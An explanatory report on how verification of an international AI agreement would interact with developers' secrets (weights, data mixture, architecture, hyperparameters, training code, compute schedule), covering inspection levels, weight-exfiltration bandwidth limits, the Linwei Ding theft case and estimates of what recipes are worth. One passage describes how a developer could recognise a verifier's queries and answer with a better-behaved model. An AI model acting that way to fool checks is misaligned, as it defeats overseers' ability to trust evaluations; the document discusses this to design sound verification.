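# Which AI developer secrets verification must touch and which it can avoid

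## What do AI developers keep secret, and what would a treaty inspector want to know?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would bind states to limits on how companies in their territory build and use their most powerful AI systems. Verification means checking whether each state, and each company in it, does what it has promised. The verifier is the body that does the checking, and inspectors are the people who work for it. Most of the evidence a verifier would need is held by private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, mixed in with the information those firms least want a competitor or a foreign government to learn. How much of that secret information a check has to involve depends on what the firm claims and how the verifier tests the claim.

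No such agreement exists, and the talks that might lead to one are at an early stage. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

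In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen the following week, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these understandings lets anyone inspect a developer. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

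### From raw data to a running model

A developer first gathers text, computer code, images and other material from the web, licensed collections and the output of other AI models, and removes duplicates and junk. It then decides which sources to train on, in what proportions and in what order. These choices make up the data mixture, which is distinct from the dataset itself. Two developers could hold the same copy of the public web and train quite different models because one gives mathematics a much larger share or saves its best material for the last weeks of training.

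Engineers also choose the network's architecture, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. They then choose the hyperparameters, which are the settings that govern training. For instance, the learning rate controls how strongly each round of examples changes the model, and the batch size is the number of examples in a round. Good values are hard to calculate in advance, so developers look for them in many smaller trial runs.

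Pretraining comes next and uses a great deal of computing. The network begins as random numbers. Software feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of fragments, often for months. The final numbers are the weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without knowing how its developer made it.

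A pretrained model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. In this post-training stage, the model learns from examples of good answers and from reinforcement learning. In the latter, it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. A task might be broken software together with the tests that a proper repair would pass. Engineers call such a set-up an environment, and a leading developer needs a great many of them. The training code includes these environments and the software that prepares the data, spreads the work across thousands of chips and recovers when some chips fail.

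Finally, the developer copies the weights onto servers that answer users' requests. Serving, trial runs and the next round of training all need the same chips, so the developer has to plan which jobs get which machines and when. The compute schedule is the part of that plan that covers training. It shows when the developer runs or intends to run training jobs, and how large they are. It doesn't describe any technology, but a rival could use it to guess when the next model is due.

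The six secrets are weights, data mixture, architecture, hyperparameters, training code and compute schedule. The industry calls the combination of architecture, hyperparameters, data mixture and training methods the training recipe. In law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because it is not generally known and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The requirement to make reasonable efforts gives developers a legal as well as a commercial reason to insist on firm limits before any outsider opens their files. Some developers, known as open-weight developers, publish their weights for download but may well keep the other five secret.

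### What firms would have to claim

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, explains why a verifier cannot avoid developers' secrets by testing only the products that anyone can buy. Such tests reveal nothing about models a developer uses only internally or for covert purposes. A dishonest developer might also recognise the verifier's questions, from their wording or from the network address they come from, and answer them with a better-behaved model. Some rules concern a model's history, which its answers do not show. So the developer has to make claims about what it does in private, and the verifier has to test those claims by examining that private work.

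The claims fall into three kinds.

- Training compute: "no run above X operations". Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. They treat a run above an agreed threshold, or one without a required licence, as a central violation to detect.
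- Capability: "this model scores below Y on a weapons test". The score would stand for how much the model could help someone build, say, a biological weapon.
- Deployment: "only evaluated models are served at scale". Here the firm makes a claim about everything running on its servers, and about the order of events: first the test, then the release.

Baker and colleagues list more hypothetical rules in a table, and most fit these three kinds or combine them. One would require regular tests of the largest models each time training compute or benchmark performance rises by a set amount. Another would halt further development or large-scale deployment of a model while it posed unmanageable risks. Others would require filters on what users can ask, or public disclosure of every frontier model and its training compute. A few fit less well. For example, if one country promised another access to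 a particular model, the recipient would want to know that the answers from a distant server came from that model.

The table is useful because its last column restates each rule as a condition on models, data and code. Baker and colleagues argue that rules with very different purposes leave the verifier with much the same job, which is to establish which models, data and code the developer used and then run the relevant test on them. They use "code" more broadly than usual, to mean mainly the training algorithms, including the architecture and hyperparameter values, so three of the six secrets fall under it. The weights fall under "models" and the mixture under "data". The column leaves out only the compute schedule, which verification touches through the records of what the chips were doing and when.

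The restatement also shows that a modest-looking claim can rest on sensitive facts. Baker and colleagues note that a compute total depends on the model's architecture and training data, so a firm that had to justify its total from first principles would have to discuss both.

An inspector can confirm that a firm kept to X and Y, but the people who drafted the rule have to judge whether those are the right limits. A model could stay under a compute ceiling and still be dangerous, and Baker and colleagues say that translating a policy goal into a technical rule is a separate, unsolved problem.

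### Declared and undeclared computing

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, checking starts with a declaration. Organisations that own or use large AI computing clusters report what they own and what they used it for. The verifier then has two jobs: to check that the declared uses comply with the rules, and to rule out large uses that nobody declared. Each job divides again, which gives four subgoals:

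- confirm that the developer really did the training or serving it declared (1.A);
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires (1.B);
- confirm that the declared clusters did no large undeclared work on the side (2.A);
- confirm that there are no large undeclared clusters (2.B).

If all four hold, no large-scale use of computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, can have broken the rules. But a cheat needs to beat only one of them and would sensibly pick the easiest, so the scheme is about as good as its weakest part. It gives no firm assurance about smaller uses, and a dangerous model served to a handful of users could escape it. Baker and colleagues base the scheme on chips because they are easier to account for than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up hardly any space.

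The three kinds of claim depend on these subgoals to different degrees. "No run above X" covers everything the developer did, so ten honestly declared small runs prove little if the developer carried out an eleventh, much larger run in another building. The same is true of "only evaluated models are served at scale". A capability claim about one named model is narrower. The verifier needs to know that it has the right model and that the test ran properly, and can worry less about the developer's other activity. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier interested only in narrower claims could skip or simplify some of the subgoals.

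The conflict over secrets is mostly about checking declarations of use. Such a declaration would include the weights, the training and usage data, the training code, and possibly intermediate results and figures on how hard the chips were working. Together these are nearly all the secrets a developer has to protect. A declaration of ownership describes data centres, and Baker and colleagues judge it much less useful to a competitor. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more sensitive information. The search for hidden data centres can rely on satellite images, customs records and energy monitoring, all of which Wasil and colleagues list, and none of which requires access to a developer's files.

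### Seeing a secret and using it

Baker and colleagues use "declare" to mean putting sensitive material, such as the weights and code, into protected computing equipment that both sides have reason to trust, so the inspector doesn't have to read it. The equipment can take in a great deal of information but release very little, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail".

For any secret, we can ask separately whether the check must use it and whether an inspector must see it. The weapons test must use the model's weights, because scoring a model requires running it, and running it requires the weights. But the inspector doesn't need to see the weights, since looking at a trillion numbers would reveal nothing about weapons. The inspector needs the score and grounds for believing that it came from the right file. An inspector might also see a secret that the check doesn't use. For example, someone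 counting chips in a data centre doesn't need the compute schedule, but might read it off a screen in the control room.

Four levels of exposure follow from this, running from none to complete:

- The secret stays untouched. The check makes no use of it.
- The developer commits to the secret by a fingerprint only. A commitment is a short string of characters, computed from a file, that fixes the file's contents without revealing them. If anyone later alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.
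- A machine processes the secret and reports a verdict.
- A person sees it.

Developers have most reason to resist the step from the third level to the fourth, because people remember what they read and sometimes change employers. Proposals differ on how often that step is necessary. Wasil and colleagues describe inspections of developers that include interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and potentially a review of code, all of which require a person to see the material. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme in which a data centre that both sides have verified runs computations without exposing private inputs. They think checks on AI development and deployment in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues also consider checks by machine plausible, but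 warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that a determined state could probably get around them until research advances. An agreement signed soon might therefore have to rely more on human inspectors than its designers would like.

The level also depends on the claim being verified, so the same secret can fall at different levels. Counting the chips in a building requires no access to the weights. A fingerprint of the weights may be enough to show that the model now serving customers is the one that passed last month's test, provided the verifier can trust that the fingerprint came from the file in use. The test itself requires a machine to run the weights.

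## How do secrets that are ideas differ from secrets that are files?

The value of an artifact secret, such as a model's weights, lies in possessing a particular file. Someone can understand, remember and reuse an idea secret, such as a developer's data mixture, without the original file, so letting a person see it can do much more damage. An inspector who spent an afternoon scrolling through a file of weights would learn almost nothing, because nobody can remember a trillion numbers, but five minutes with the table that sets out the data mixture might be enough to learn the whole secret.

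### What makes an idea hard to guard

RAND has studied the two kinds of secret separately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers weights, which are files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These "insights" include architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning and choosing data, and methods for running a finished model efficiently. They exclude weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

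Twenty experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, rated how feasible various attacks would be and how well defences would hold. They considered five grades of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state prepared to spend up to $1 billion. The result was a list of 44 attack routes and a set of five security levels, each made up of measures meant to stop one grade of attacker.

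Thirty-eight of the routes come from the earlier work on weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six, mainly because people can talk about an idea or see it. The workshop participants worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or at a conference. Inspectors would be another group who could see or overhear ideas. The ratings for technical break-ins matter less for inspectors, who would be let in.

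Most of the twenty were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also do not try to measure how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do. Their work is therefore better evidence of how ideas get out than of which ideas matter most.

The paper describes an insight by six properties. The first four affect how hard the insight is to guard, and the last two affect how much a rival would want it.

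- Size: one person can carry a short trick out in their head, but not a system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: the more employees need an idea for their work, the more people can leak it.
- Medium: the same idea may sit in code, slides, chat logs and an engineer's memory, and each is open to different kinds of theft.
- Observability: outsiders can partly infer some ideas from a model's answers, speed or published test results. An inspector who sees one of these gives away less.
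- Transferability: an idea that works across many models and types of hardware is worth more than one tied to a single system.
- Shelf life: an idea loses its edge when something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently, which can take weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which was short enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call. A developer therefore can't protect only a few large items and give visitors free access to the rest.

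### What a rival gains

A thief who steals a model's weights can immediately run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. RAND's 2024 report lists only two further requirements: enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. A stolen insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it may improve every model the thief later trains.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. Suppose a rival had obtained the core techniques before anyone described them publicly. It would have had no new model to deploy. It could, however, have made any language model it trained much more usable, and the advantage would have compounded from one generation to the next. For this reason they consider some insights more valuable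 strategically than any single model. (Estimates of what particular secrets are worth are a separate matter.)

The advantage an insight gives depends on who receives it. A training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although that person could sell it to someone who has them. This complicates a treaty because the states with the most reason to inspect each other's leading developers are likely to have leading developers of their own. An inspector's home country may therefore be one of the few places that could use a stolen recipe immediately. Recruiting inspectors from countries without large AI industries would reduce the risk that their home countries use a stolen recipe, but not the risk that someone sells it.

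### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, meaning that its weights consist of 2 trillion numbers, and that the developer stores each number in one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes. Suppose also that the room where the inspectors work has one outgoing data line, which carries 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. With 8 bits to a byte, sending the file would take:

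2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days.

Sending the file out would take six months with the line running at full speed, and someone would surely notice. The protection depends on the line being slow, because at 1 gigabit per second the transfer would take less than four and a half hours. It also depends on there being no other way to get the file out. A portable drive can hold 2 terabytes, enough for the file, so inspectors would have to leave their own devices outside.

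Developers already use the large size of weights to help protect them. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic described preliminary limits on how much data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It expected to eventually make the limits tight enough that an attacker who had broken into its systems would find it very difficult to extract the weights before being noticed. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's request for access to the weights.

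The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed sharply about restricting the output of systems that have access to weights. Some thought it an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to them. The concern about users is weaker in an inspection, because the protected equipment that Baker and colleagues propose could work by releasing a single word, whereas a commercial service has to send out answers all day.

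A table of the data mixture, listing 50 sources with a short name and a percentage for each, takes about 20 characters a row, or 1,000 bytes in all, and would cross the same line in 8 thousandths of a second. Slowing the line to one kilobyte a day would make the weights take more than 5 million years to send, but the table would still get out within a day. An inspector could also copy the table into a notebook or remember the ten largest entries. Even an honest inspector has to send home written findings, which will usually be longer than the table, so a channel that can carry the findings can usually carry the mixture too.

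Limits on outgoing data can protect weights from inspectors, but they do little to protect ideas. To protect an idea, the developer has to limit what people see. It could also ask to review inspectors' notes before the notes leave the building, but the inspectors could still remember the idea.

Training code falls between the two. A training system with 50,000 lines of about 40 characters takes up 2 megabytes. No inspector could memorise that much, but the slow line could carry it in 16 seconds. A developer could let an inspector read parts of the code on a screen, as long as the inspector could not copy them.

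### The theft of Google's documents

The Linwei Ding case shows how easily material of this intermediate size can leave a company. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's network to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. As plain text, 2,000 pages would come to about 6 megabytes, which the slow line could carry in less than a minute. Diagrams would add to that, but the total would still be far smaller than a large model's weights.

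The documents described Google's AI chips and the systems built around them, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. Chip designs are not among the six secrets that matter here, but the software for coordinating chips is close to training code. The Justice Department's account does not mention model weights.

Ding was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His need for investors fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' point about stolen insights. The documents could have saved him years of design work, but he would still have had to find the money, chips and engineers.

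In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September the court sentenced him to a year in prison less one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

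The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it yielded thousands of pages. But Ding was an employee who could copy files from the company's network for months. An inspector on a short visit, with no account on that network, would have far less opportunity. The case supports a strict rule against copying more than it supports keeping inspectors out.

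### Sorting the six secrets

The table below sorts the secrets by how a visitor could carry them off. The sizes are rough estimates for a large model.

| Secret | Kind | Approximate size | What would keep it from a visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Artifact | Terabytes | Limits on outgoing data and on devices |
| Data mixture | Idea | A kilobyte | Keeping it out of sight |
| Architecture | Idea | A few kilobytes | Keeping it out of sight, including the layout of the weight file |
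| Hyperparameters | Idea | A few kilobytes | Keeping them out of sight |
| Training code | Artifact containing ideas | Megabytes | A ban on copying, and keeping the key passages out of sight |
| Compute schedule | Idea, but short-lived | A few kilobytes | Keeping it out of sight until it is out of date |

A raw dataset is an artifact, even though the mixture is an idea. RAND's 2024 report repeats a rumour that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than 10 terabytes of data, which would take about two and a half years to send down the slow line. The report also notes that training data often come from public sources or commercial suppliers, so a rival could gather much of the same material, but not the developer's choice of proportions and order. An inspector could learn a good deal about the proportions from a list of folders and their sizes, without opening any documents.

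Weights have a similar weakness because they disclose the architecture. A weight file typically stores its numbers in labelled grids, and the labels and dimensions show how many layers the network has and how wide they are. A list of these is tiny compared with the file, so even if a developer blocked every attempt to copy the weights, someone who glanced at the list could still learn the architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to weights can reveal some of the other innovations that went into them.

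The architecture is also hard to keep within a small group. RAND pointed out in 2024 that many employees need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run efficiently. But most people who use the weights never need to read the file, because they can work through software that runs the model and doesn't let them copy the weights.

Training code may be far too long to memorise, but its central trick may take up only a few lines that an engineer could explain aloud, so the code's length offers little protection. The trick will probably also appear in design documents and messages. Interviews carry a related risk, since knowing what a developer tried without success can save a rival months of work, and that knowledge may never have been in the code.

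The compute schedule belongs with the ideas because it is short and easy to remember, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude computing resources from their definition of an insight. Unlike a good architecture, it loses most of its value once the dates have passed, so a developer might reasonably agree to show inspectors last year's schedule but refuse to show next year's. However, a check made a year late can't stop a forbidden training run.

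### Limiting what people see

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that the main defence for ideas is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. The report gives the example of Dr. Chen, a researcher at an imaginary company who chooses training data and needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe varies with the data. With no barriers, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second security level, the team that owns the recipe sends her only a summary.

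At the third, the company logs the summary and watches for unusual patterns of requests. At the fourth, two people must approve the transfer, and each copy carries a unique mark so the company can trace a leak. At the fifth, the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

These measures are expensive, and at the upper two levels they also restrict travel, remote work and ordinary conversation between colleagues. The experts generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it had these drawbacks, but they disagreed about when the benefits outweighed them. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential.

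Current best practice at leading developers falls short of Security Level 5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, so a top intelligence service may already be able to reach some of these secrets. Inspectors would add to that existing risk by an amount that depends on the limits placed on their visits. Arms inspectors have long worked under such limits, known as managed access.

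Like Dr. Chen, an inspector has a specific question and doesn't need the whole recipe. But Dr. Chen can trust her colleagues' summary because they have no reason to mislead her. A developer that had broken the rules would want to hide it from an inspector, so its own summary would prove very little.

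## What is each secret worth to a rival who obtains it?

Limits on what inspectors see cost money and slow an inspection down, so a developer has to decide which secrets deserve the strictest ones. That depends largely on how much a rival would gain, which in turn depends on:

- the cost of recreating the secret, including chips, staff and failed attempts;
- the time saved, meaning how much sooner the rival could reach the same capability;
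- the secret's shelf life, or how long it stays useful;
- whatever else the rival needs before the secret is of any use.

Most of the evidence covers several secrets together, and some of it is about models that are now old. It is enough to rank the secrets roughly by value to a rival, but not to estimate how much each one is worth.

### The cost of finding out what works

The training run that produces a finished model follows a long series of experiments, which cost more than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two costs at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, the research group that published their article. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, they used spending figures the companies disclosed when selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To price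 the final runs, they estimated how many operations it took to train each released model, converted those into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour.

| Developer | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

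The percentages are rough. One video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, and Denain and Wu could only narrow its cost to between $5 million and $51 million.

Stealing a finished model's weights would save a rival the cost of the experiments and the final training run. With only the recipe, the rival could skip many of the experiments but would still have to pay for a run and wait perhaps three months for it to finish. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, a stolen recipe could at best have cut the bill from $5 billion to about $500 million. The real saving would have been smaller, because some of the other $4.5 billion paid for synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

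Spending has grown much larger since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Neither total separates spending on research from spending on serving customers.

If followers could easily learn from the leaders, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research computing budget on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. But both companies spent several times as much on other research computing as on final runs, so they hadn't learned everything they needed from outside.

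### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

A recipe is worth stealing only if methods matter much beside the sheer quantity of computing. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They gathered 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, with an estimate of each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted a regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to a result. Theirs divides a model's performance into four parts:

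- scaling, the effect of the model's training compute;
- shared progress, the improvement that developers in general made from one period to the next at the same compute;
- a developer effect, which is how much better a company's models tend to do than their compute and release date would predict;
- a remainder peculiar to the individual model.

They call the developer effect "secret sauce" and measure performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing a developer's effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result converts the effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 converts to about 60, so its models did as well as models from small developers that used about 60 times as much compute.

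At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance to compute. They compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored 85% to Llama's 30%, using nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. They estimate that the extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies' secret sauce added only 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which more than cancelled both of these gains.

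Methods matter much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and developers' secret methods contributed about equally to that drop. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, differences between developers explain 14%, and differences specific to individual models account for 47%.

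The largest developer effect, Nvidia's, is equivalent to about 61 times as much compute, but it is measured against small developers. A leading developer that inspects another leading developer's secrets, or benefits from someone who does, starts from a much better position than a small developer does. Estimates for the major developers span a 27-fold range, with DeepSeek lowest at 2.3. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic are about 10 and 9, with standard errors nearly as large as the effects. The data therefore can't rule out that these two companies had no advantage over small developers, even though their secrets are probably among the ones rivals want most.

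Models from the same company also differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible reasons. A thief would then want the recipe for a particularly good model, and the company's general know-how might be a poor substitute.

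The study has serious limits for this question. Its data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and depend heavily on reinforcement learning. When Mertens and colleagues added ten early reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Their compute figures for leading closed models are estimates made by outsiders.

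The developer effect also combines data quality, engineering and the use of teacher models, which are stronger models whose answers a new model learns from. A developer therefore can't use it to decide which of the six secrets to guard. A small model that learned from a large teacher will look more efficient than it is, because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

A run 5,000 times larger requires more chips, but it also requires software that keeps many thousands of machines working together. The regression counts the result of that engineering as compute, so good training code could be worth a lot to a rival with plenty of chips without showing up as secret sauce.

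### The dispute over secret sauce

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for guarding ideas in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that within a few years algorithmic secrets would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times larger. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Developers had published most of their methods until shortly before he wrote, which he thought explained why open-weight models were fairly good. Now that the leaders had stopped publishing, he expected American developers to pull years ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked.

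Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. He expected weights to become decisive later, once a model could carry out AI research by itself.

Buck and Anders are much more sceptical in *How useful is the information you get*. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future from outside. To him, architecture and algorithms seem the least important part of what insiders know. He points out that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data, and he doesn't think the data mixtures that open-weight developers keep secret matter much.

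But Buck is judging what would help someone make AI safer. A safety researcher might learn nothing from a data mixture that could save a competitor months of trial runs. Buck's figure of 2.5 months is also a personal guess, although he says it is close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

The two claims are far apart when converted into compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, with great uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. At a threefold yearly fall, 2.5 months of progress is worth about 1.3 times as much compute, and at a tenfold fall, about 1.6 times. Aschenbrenner predicts at least a tenfold advantage, which would equal about two years of progress at the slower rate or one year at the faster. The conversion is rough because Buck's figure wasn't meant to measure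 efficiency and Aschenbrenner was describing the future.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

If the leading developers' secrets gave them a lead of years, models that anyone can download should be years behind. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a combined index of tests.

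Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had appeared, and Kimi was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer delays:

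- Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own capability index between January and May 2026.
- For skill at cyberattacks, the UK government's AI institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares tests whose questions are public, where the delay was four to six months, with tests whose questions are private, where it was eight to ten.

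The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can't tune a model to questions it hasn't seen. Raschka also notes that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Even so, a delay of three to ten months is much shorter than the years Aschenbrenner expected.

A short delay doesn't settle the dispute, because it could mean that there are few important secrets or that important secrets don't stay secret, and Aschenbrenner allowed for leaks. Open-weight developers also tend to have less compute, which explains part of the delay. But Buck and Anders concede that many open-weight models learned from closed models' answers, so the models' scores understate how far behind their developers' own methods are.

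The history of reasoning models suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. OpenAI had the methods behind its first reasoning model, o1, for at least ten months before releasing it in September 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, 130 days after o1 by Raschka's count. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1's was ten times higher.

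Other developers followed o1 within months too. The announcement may have helped them by showing that the approach worked, since a company that knows a problem has a solution can safely put more people on it. A rival that stole OpenAI's methods in late 2023 could have gained nearly a year on everyone else, but would have gained very little by stealing them in early 2025. This suggests that ideas behind unreleased models deserve much stricter protection than ideas already used in a product.

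### Which parts of the recipe matter most

*Situational Awareness* mostly treats algorithmic secrets as one thing, but an inspector may need to see one part of a training recipe and not another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

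Neither is a secret now, since Google published the transformer in 2017 and its subsidiary DeepMind published the rule in 2022. But OpenAI and Anthropic staff knew the rule before DeepMind published it, according to Buck and Anders. Of the six secrets, the rule is closest to a hyperparameter, because it would fit in one sentence and it lost its value as a secret when it was published.

The gains also depended on the size of the run. For very small runs of 10^16 operations, they might have been only 20-fold, whereas a well-known earlier estimate put algorithmic progress over ten years at 22,000-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly finds that many past improvements helped more at larger scale. A rival with a large cluster would therefore usually gain more from a new architecture than a rival with a small one.

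More recent progress seems to owe more to data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that trained models on combinations of published model designs and public training datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data contributed more than better designs. This is compatible with the 72% figure because the transformer was already two years old in 2019. The experiment used small models, covered only pretraining, and couldn't include anything developers had kept secret.

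*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experience in the industry. It describes most recent architecture changes as minor compared with the improvement in data. Its main exception is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which also depends on good datasets.

However, better data requires not only a better mixture but also the material itself and the part of the training code that cleans and filters it. Costello (2025) gives an example in *Datasets are Where Its At*, a blog post for the AI company Ceramic. Alibaba tried various proportions for one of its programming models, settled on 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics, and published the result. A rival who had stolen the proportions before publication would have avoided the trial runs but would still have had to collect, filter and partly generate 5.2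 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training data.

Costello considers the usual filtering methods simple and the architecture of Alibaba's models entirely standard. He concludes that a model's weights are not much more valuable than its raw dataset, because the way to turn the data into weights is well known. That is true only for someone who can afford the final training run. He also says the hard part is knowing which data are valuable, which is a reason to take the data mixture more seriously than Buck and Anders do.

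Much of what is secret about reinforcement learning is in the training code. Epoch AI argues that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task, so a rival trying to catch up still has to build the environments and the software to run them. Stealing working environments would save it much of that work. They would also take time to rebuild even after everyone understood the idea, unlike a trick that can be explained in a sentence. None of the studies measures the value of the environments separately.

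### How distillation lowers the value of weights

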